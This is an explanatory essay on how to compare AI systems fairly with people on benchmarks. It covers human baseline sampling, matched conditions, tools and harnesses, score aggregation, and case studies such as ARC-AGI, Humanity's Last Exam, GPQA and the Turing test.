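Setting the bar at what an ordinary adult can do is of little use without a fair test of whether a machine clears it. A test score reflects the conditions of the test as well as ability, and people and machines seldom take a test under the same conditions.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), explains the problem using Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and probably drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

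A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wants researchers to make similar allowances for machines, and gives three ways of doing so, with examples from image recognition:

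- Give the machine a human limitation. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a program calls it a dog. Elsayed and colleagues made the programs look through a model of the human retina. The alterations that still fooled them added doglike features, and people who glimpsed the pictures took them for dogs too.
- Give people a machine's limitation. Some programs classify a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels to choose from, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
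- Give each side a version of the task that suits it. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs had shown only a gradual decline, but on patches that researchers had selected for people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches for the programs instead, their accuracy collapsed too.

This approach risks excusing every failure, since someone can always blame the conditions. To guard against that, researchers can change the suspected condition and see whether the score rises. Even if it does, knowledge that a system can show only in a laboratory is not much use to an employer.

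### The people in the comparison

An evaluator who says that a machine has beaten "humans" should say which humans. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers measured human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English comprehension. For six of the ten, the creators hired online workers, gave them 30 practice examples, and kept only those who scored at or above the workers' median. Five workers then answered each question, and the majority's answer counted as the human one.

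The human score on those six tests was therefore the majority vote of a group of better-than-average workers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A machine that scored 90% would beat each of the five but score below their majority vote. For another of the ten tests, researchers averaged people's individual scores, so the human scores in the results were not all calculated the same way.

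The sample of people also has to be large enough. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Its website once said that these people had outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed out that claim. The 1.8-point lead was always weak evidence, because if the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for similar people could plausibly lie anywhere between 76% and 91%.

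Estimating a system's percentile requires testing even more people. A system that is better than only 72% of the population has about a 5% chance of beating all nine people in a random sample. To show with the same confidence that a system is above the 99th percentile, it would have to beat everyone in a random sample of 299, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. That is enough to show that people can solve the puzzles, but not to estimate how well a typical person does on each.

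A large sample can still be unrepresentative, since 299 students at one university represent only that university. Declerck and colleagues found that benchmark creators often leave out the number of participants, their background and their nationality. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology. Developers following it should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why. These rules aren't specific to chemistry or biology, so anyone announcing AGI could follow them.

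### Instructions, practice and time

Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to get the same instructions, worked examples and answer format. Examples matter because they show what the tester means. One SuperGLUE task asks whether one sentence follows from another, and reasonable people differ about how strictly to take "follows". The workers who did this task first practised on 20 examples. A model without examples would have to guess how strict to be, and might lose marks even if it understood both sentences.

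Machines can also have the advantage. The programs that led the SuperGLUE rankings had been trained specifically for its tasks, while the people had seen a few dozen examples at most. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) credit the researcher Andrew Lampinen with showing how important it is to match conditions carefully when comparing language models with people.

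People and models can receive the same instructions and still face different tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people received instructions that matched the models' prompts, but they played a graphical game while the models played a text version. That is reasonable for models that work with text, but a picture may make it easier to keep track of what has happened, so the format could explain some of the difference in scores. Having a second group of people play the text version would show how much.

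Equal time is hard to define, because a language model can write a page while a person is still reading the question. Declerck and colleagues report that workers on SQuAD, a reading test, were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. At 24 seconds a question, a person may give a wrong answer only because they are hurrying. For most abilities, it would be fairer to let both the person and the model work until more time no longer helps, and to report speed separately. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measure, though they point out that in some tasks, such as driving, a correct answer that comes too late is useless.

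### Tools, and whether to test the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test a whole AI system, including whatever its makers have built in. Evaluators used to test a model alone, but today's products add search, software tools, stored instructions and sometimes calls to other AI systems. Companies often don't disclose how these parts fit together, so separating them may be impossible, and testing only the model wouldn't show how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the brain also consists of connected systems with different functions.

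They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the same model then seems more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. ARC-AGI-3 has shown how much a harness can change a score. They say people should at least have the same tools as the system.

Mismatched tools can reverse a result, as these invented scores show:

| | Without tools | With tools |
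|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 40% | 90% |
| AI system | 35% | 85% |

People score 5 points higher than the system in both columns. If the evaluator lets the system search the internet but takes away the participants' phones, the system scores 45 points higher than people.

People and machines with access to the same tools may not benefit equally from them. An adult who has never programmed gains nothing from a programming tool that the system uses constantly. That may be a real difference in ability, but a participant who can't find the search button in an unfamiliar program just needs ten minutes of practice. Some systems also run many copies of a model and combine their answers. A fair human comparison for these systems would be a group of people, like SuperGLUE's committee of five, rather than one person working alone.

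If participants may use any website, they can now consult chatbots, including the system they are being compared with. If they do, the human baseline will partly measure the machine's ability. Online workers may use chatbots even when the rules forbid it, so evaluators need to supervise them or detect it some other way.

Whether to allow tools depends on what the evaluator wants to know. People and machines should both go without search in a test of memory, but both should have the usual office software in a test of whether a system can do an office job. Turning tools off, as *A Definition of AGI* does, helps diagnose a weak memory, but it doesn't show that a system with good built-in search is less capable at work.

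### Effort

People do badly on tests when they don't care about the result. If one participant in ten clicks at random on a yes-or-no test and the rest score 95%, the average falls to 90.5%. SuperGLUE's creators paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks they ran themselves, but workers on another of its tests earned an average of $3.60 an hour, as Declerck and colleagues report. On a third, where the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay lowered some of these scores, but nobody has repeated the tests with higher pay to check.

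Promising a model money doesn't have the same effect as paying a person. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models with and without an offer of money. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the offer and 68.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt told the models that they were human participants, they averaged 68.6% with or without the offer. Evaluators should therefore pay people properly, but not expect an offer of payment in a model's prompt to affect its accuracy.

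### Choosing the questions

A fair test needs questions that neither side has seen. In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally has a false belief. Ying and colleagues point out that this test and its answer probably appear many times in the text that language models learn from, so a model could answer correctly from memory.

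Keeping the questions private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, prevents models from learning them in training. *A Definition of AGI* suggests a simpler check, which is to rephrase known questions or write similar ones. If a model's score drops sharply when the story of Sally and her marble is rewritten with a plumber and a spanner, the model had learned the story and not how to reason about beliefs. People should take the altered test too, since the unfamiliar wording may also make it harder for them.

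A machine may be able to answer even a new question with a trick. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that identified malignant skin cancers partly by looking for a ruler in the photograph, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Testing each ability in several formats makes such tricks less useful. A student who has learned to spot the longest option in a multiple-choice exam will do worse when asked to write the answer. Using varied tasks also helps to cover the whole ability. Psychologists have used 220 different tasks and measures for theory of mind, according to a review that Ying and colleagues cite, but many AI benchmarks use only versions of the Sally–Anne test.

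The questions should also range from very easy to very hard for people. If a test contains only research mathematics, nearly every adult scores zero, so the results can't distinguish a good reader from a poor one. A test of only hard questions can also miss a machine's failures on easy ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

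These results are good evidence that leading models still had gaps in late 2026. They don't show how common such gaps are in daily life, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions where failure would be surprising. Consistency is also hard for people. Someone who misses one easy question in fifty will get four in a row right only 92% of the time.

### Answer keys, margins of error and outside checks

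A test's official answers are sometimes wrong. One SuperGLUE question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose a mark, so a program that has learned the answer-writers' habits may score higher. If a tenth of a test's official answers were wrong, a person who understood everything would score 90%, and a machine could appear superhuman by reproducing the mistakes.

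Ying and colleagues checked 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks with 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. People rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

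Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because participants moved a slider instead of picking an answer. Ying and colleagues also chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as humour and morality, so the figure wouldn't apply to arithmetic. But a model that scores 95% on such a benchmark may only be good at predicting its official answers. Ying and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with the whole spread of people's answers. This works well for testing whether a model is human-like, but a question without a right answer can't show whether people or the model are better.

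A fair comparison must also account for the uncertainty in each score. BoolQ, another part of SuperGLUE, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. People scored 89.0%, and the five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. The systems answered the whole test of more than 3,000 questions, but the human score came from only 100 of them, so it has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. All five systems' scores fall within that margin, so their apparent lead could be due to chance.

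A machine's score is also uncertain, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Burnell and colleagues list this randomness as one of three main sources of uncertainty, along with poorly designed tasks and tasks that measure something other than the intended ability.

They also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. A company that tests its own product may unintentionally favour it in many small choices, such as how long people get and which harness to use. Researchers with nothing to sell can be biased too. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study to show how starting from human perception can distort researchers' interpretation of a machine's results. Trying out the materials beforehand is a good precaution. *A framework for rigorous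 evaluation of human performance* praises a study of object recognition by Rajalingham and colleagues, who checked their images in a pilot study, recruited a large group of people, and gave people and models matching trials.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Most of these requirements appear in the protocol that Burnell and colleagues proposed in March 2026. It covers ten cognitive faculties, which they chose from research in psychology and neuroscience:

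| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
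| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular subjects |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

The protocol has three stages:

1. The evaluator tests the system on private tasks that cover every faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and have passed an independent check.
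2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the evaluator works out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and plots the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. They would want to scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten further, because no practical sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

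The protocol leaves some decisions open. An evaluator could score a faculty by combining the results of its tasks or by using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions the test-taker got right and how hard each one is. Some abilities also have no exact human counterpart. For example, language models receive text directly, while people have to see or touch it. Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

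Many of the tests needed for a fair comparison don't exist yet. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to design tests for the five faculties that existing tests cover least well: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It offered $200,000 in prizes, with results due on 1 June. Even with good tests, they say, researchers would have to find out how a low score on each faculty affects real work.

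### The ten-part score in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its framework on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The framework takes ten abilities from the theory, each worth ten points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as an AGI.

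| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still showed only these two models, though both were well behind the leading systems by then.

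The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions. But two graders may give the same system different total scores. The examples are also in English and assume some cultural knowledge. For instance, one history question is about the aims of the American civil rights movement, which an educated adult in Vietnam may never have studied.

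Full marks are also harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests. In *A Definition of AGI*, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, not simply someone with a college degree. Burnell and colleagues list the framework among existing efforts that they think don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or make robust comparisons with people. Their own protocol would provide that comparison by testing a sample of people, but it has no published GPT-5 scores to compare with the 57%.

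### How the aggregation rule decides the verdict

A total of 57 is an average, and averaging lets a strength make up for any weakness. GPT-5's ten points for mathematics count as much as the ten it failed to get for storing memories. Other rules give quite different results from the same ten scores:

| Rule | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for all ten parts | 57% |
| Storage worth 30% of the total, the other nine sharing 70% | 44% |
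| At least half marks on a majority of parts | Fails, with five parts out of ten |
| At least half marks on every part | Fails |
| Full marks on every part | Fails, with two parts out of ten |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* looks for a middle way between averaging and requiring a pass on everything. It uses the generalised mean

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten parts, written as fractions, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest parts matter more. GPT-5's 57% becomes 49% at p = 0.5. At p = 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's zero for storage then makes the whole result zero.

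The paper combines the results for every p from −1 to 1 into a score of 24% for GPT-5, compared with 58% by its version of the ordinary average. It describes 24% as more realistic, partly because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests may not be comparable. The measure is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on storage, its geometric mean would rise from zero to 39%, although its memory would be hardly any better.

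Whether a system passes a test based on percentiles also depends on how the scores are combined. A system at the 99th percentile on eight faculties and the 20th on two has an average percentile of about 83, but it fails a rule that requires at least the median on every faculty.

The figure of 83 also isn't the system's rank among people, because few people are near the 99th percentile on eight faculties at once. A fair ranking would compare the system's average with people's averages. If scores are normally distributed and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, the system averages 1.69 standard deviations above the mean on each faculty. People's averages vary less than their separate scores, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the system's average is about 2.3 standard deviations above the typical person's, or roughly the 99th percentile overall. Depending on the comparison used,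 an evaluator could honestly report either that the system outperforms 99% of people or that it fails to match the average person.

### Which rule fits the word "general"

An average score alone doesn't measure generality well, because it can hide the lack of an essential ability. Under the framework in *A Definition of AGI*, a system could score 90% with no ability to store new memories. The paper warns that such a system would be badly impaired, and compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts.

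A weakness in one part limits a mind less than it limits an engine, however. People with poor memories write lists, and people who can't judge distances take the bus instead of driving. How far a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task, and we need evidence about real work, not just a formula for combining scores, to determine it.

Requiring the median on every faculty has the opposite fault, because most people would fail. A better rule would require a low minimum score on every faculty, to ensure breadth, and a typical score overall. If scores on different faculties had correlations of 0.5, about 75% of people would pass a minimum at the 5th percentile, and about 93% would pass one at the 1st. The system with two scores at the 20th percentile would pass either minimum. A system that could store no new memories would fail, because nearly everyone can store some.

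This rule would still exclude Clive Wearing, the musician with severe amnesia. An evaluator could allow one failure to include him, but then a machine with the same gap would also pass. People who object to that may be calling Wearing intelligent because of what he can understand and play, but judging the machine by whether it can be left to do a job, which Wearing could not. *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing the whole profile of scores as well as the total, so that an employer who needs someone to remember last week's instructions can see the zero for memory storage.

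## Where existing benchmarks set the human bar

Test-makers need an aggregation rule for people as well as for machines, because they have to turn many participants' results into a single human score. They can take the average, take the best result, or count a question as solved by humans if anyone in the group solved it. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, these rules give human scores that differ by almost 50 points.

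### ARC-AGI-1: two testers or 1,729 online workers

Chollet released the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be that objects fall, so shapes that float in the first grid lie along the bottom of the second.

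Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) admit in *ARC-AGI-2* that the first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, lacked a reliable human baseline. Two people tried its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the two solved all the tasks between them but shouldn't be assumed to be typical. The post contrasts them with 1,729 online workers in an independent study, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each of those tasks, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. The human score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore 64%, 98%, 99% or 100%, depending on who is tested, on which tasks, and how their results are combined.

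The choice mattered in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with a modest amount of computing and 88% with far more. Both scores were above the average online worker's but below those of the two testers. The comparison with the workers is rough, because people have generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones. The leading models of November 2026 score 98.5% according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so they have caught up with the testers too on this version.

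### ARC-AGI-2 and what 100% means

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each task. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. If the red rectangle has two holes, every other shape with two holes must turn red. The test-taker has to realise that the rectangles are a key, count the holes in each shape, and colour it to match.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 407 members of the public and lists the human score as 100%, though no individual is known to have scored that. The figure means that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. A task with several parts could pass the first round of selection if participants solved just one part.

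Individual participants did much worse. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the grids they attempted during testing, including grids left out of the final benchmark. According to the LessWrong post's reading of a chart in the paper, about 4.8 people on average solved each of the 120 tasks used to rank commercial models. Nine or ten people tried each task, so the average participant scored 53% or lower.

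A group of mediocre solvers can produce a human score near 100%. Suppose nine people try every task, each with an independent 50% chance of solving it, and a task counts as solvable by humans if at least two succeed. The chance of that is 502/512, or about 98%, so almost every task would count even though each person fails about half of them. In effect, the group is scored as if each task went only to the members who can do it, which makes this a small version of the best-human-per-task standard.

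The selection rule also lets in some tasks that are hard for most people. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that two or more of nine randomly chosen testers will solve it.

On the other hand, 53% probably understates what a typical person could do with enough time. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so the best way to make money was to skip anything that looked hard. Chollet and colleagues counted a task as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds, even if they then skipped it.

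AI systems passed the average participant's score long before they approached the committee's. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-5.2 reached about 53% at the end of that year. The LessWrong post predicted that no model would ever exceed 95%, but ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. Smaller systems have improved quickly too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's contest for open-source programs scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

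Some of this progress may come from practice that the human participants never had. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given an ARC-AGI-2 task as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC material.

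### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, finished all nine levels.

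The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used, and takes the person in the middle as the baseline. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. The system's score for the level is

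S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the system used. The paper's printed formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both limit a level to 115%.

Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, using 30, 36, 40, 52 and 70 actions. The baseline is then 40. A system that needs 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 64%, and one that needs 80 scores 25%. The same formula gives the people these scores:

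| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 30 | 115% |
| Second | 36 | 115% |
| Third, the baseline | 40 | 100% |
| Fourth | 52 | 59% |
| Fifth | 70 | 33% |
| The other five | Did not finish | 0% |

The ten people average 42%, and half of them scored zero. The "median human" at 100% is the median of only the five who succeeded, and came third out of all ten.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Someone who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A player who finishes only four levels can earn at most 10/15, however fast they are. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

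### What a typical participant would get

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only six games had more than half of their players reach the end. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it. Only two of 14 finished bp35, though most of the others got close.

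OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from these records that the average participant would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure fits the completion rates. A LessWrong user, momom2, made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from the paper's charts.

The same user called the claim that people solve 100% of the games while AI solves less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its statistics to get the result it wanted. The user objected that a game enters the benchmark only if at least two people finish it, and that the baseline then ignores everyone who fails. The user also objected that squaring makes a slow system look much worse than it is. A system that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, which a casual reader could take to mean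 that it fails three-quarters of the games.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the squaring separates systems nearly as efficient as people from clearly less efficient ones, and penalises trying moves at random. It gives the later levels more weight because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck. These are good reasons for ranking machines this way, but they don't address the complaint about the baseline, because a reader who sees "human: 100%" will naturally think of a typical person.

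The original baseline was even higher. At launch, ARC Prize compared systems with the second-best person on each level, who used 36 actions in the example above. The system that needed 50 actions would have scored 52% instead of 64%. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median, explaining that one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. It also raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, because it said somebody who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't score 100%. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

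Even if the human level is set at the average participant's score of about 48%, the models of March 2026 were far below it, with the best scoring 0.5%.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, because the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI found this problem with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

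ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not its hidden reasoning. The other harness, the provider adapter, lets a model use the memory features its maker built. The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness.

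The harness can even change which model comes first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives standard-harness scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in two posts from November 2026. On ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, the order is reversed:

| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's listed result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
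| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) to Sol's score without it (7.8%). Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

The foundation has good reason to use a single interface when comparing models from different companies. The Decoder reports that the foundation gave this reason when defending its official scores after OpenAI published the results for Sol. The foundation also worries that a harness can contain its designers' solutions. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first game evidently came from the researchers who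 built the harness.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. The participants in San Francisco kept their train of thought from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions, a person would have to write a note, make a move, forget everything else, and start again from the note. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage under the standard conditions. Perhaps it should, but a typical adult might not be able to, and nobody has tested people that way.

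The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. For tu93, Astra wrote one program to navigate the maze, another to fight the guards and a third to predict the patrols. The human participants had neither programming tools nor a notepad, so this arrangement favours the machine.

People had the advantage of seeing a coloured picture, while the models received the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception of these grids, not planning, determines the scores. The foundation denies that perception is the obstacle, citing how well Opus 4.6 did on one game in the same format with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run programs on the record of the game, and a program can pick out the objects in a grid of numbers, so the result doesn't show that the model could see them unaided.

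The choice of human baseline matters more here than the choice of harness. If the average participant scores about 48%, Astra beats that person with either harness. The real gap is probably wider, since the 48% comes from the easier public games and Astra's scores come from private ones. The harness changes whether Astra meets the bar only if the bar is the median successful player.

Astra passed that bar as well. In a run with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it beat the median successful player on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, slightly less than the best one. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That description is modest, because each level's median excludes the people who never finished it. The participants also had little reason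 to save moves, because the foundation paid them $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took.

Counting actions doesn't measure how much money a run costs. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says Astra's result is not proof of it. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people have to learn. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the result impressive but agrees that it doesn't prove AGI, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

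### Humanity's Last Exam: every specialist at once

ARC-AGI's makers look for problems that people find easy. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, looked for problems that people find hard. They collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of an ancient inscription in Palmyrene script.

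The exam sets its human bar at the combined knowledge of all these specialists. Someone who could answer every question in one of a hundred equally large subjects, and none in the others, would score 1%. Any model that scores well must know more across these subjects than any one person. Phan and colleagues report no score for a person or group taking the whole exam, so a model's result can't be converted into a human percentile.

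Leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out in January 2025, partly because of how its questions were chosen. Specialists submitted their questions to several leading models, and the organisers took only those that the models got wrong. ARC-AGI has the opposite rule, keeping only games that people can finish. In April 2026, Anthropic reported about 57% on the exam for Claude Mythos Preview, or 65% with tools such as web search.

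Nobody knows what score a perfect candidate would get on Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology. Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, write that a high score would not on its own suggest AGI, because the exam covers only closed questions with answers that can be checked.

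### GPQA: experts and clever outsiders

GPQA, by David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues (2023), is better designed for comparisons with people, because it has two human reference groups. Experts wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web.

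A model's score can therefore be compared with those of both the outsiders and the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, just above the outsiders. The comparison is close to the one Morris and colleagues ask for, which is with adults who have the skill in question.

Most companies now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues picked questions that the experts had generally got right and most of the outsiders had got wrong. On these, the same experts score about 81% and the outsiders 22%, which is worse than guessing. The selection itself widens the gap, because it favors questions where the experts guessed correctly or the outsiders were unlucky. When OpenAI gave the Diamond questions to new experts in 2024, they scored about 70%. Their score is the better baseline because nobody had used their answers to choose the questions.

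Claude Mythos Preview scored about 95% in April 2026, far above either figure. The expert baseline combines different people's scores, because the physicists answered only physics questions. If the three subjects had equal numbers of questions, someone who scored 81% in their own subject and 22% in the other two would score about 42% overall.

### The Turing test: whoever is on the other end

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with 126 students and 158 online workers for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes before choosing.

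When judges had to decide which of two participants was human, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

As with ARC-AGI-3, the result depended heavily on the setup around the model. Jones and Bergen got the 73% by telling GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knows internet slang. Without that character, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time.

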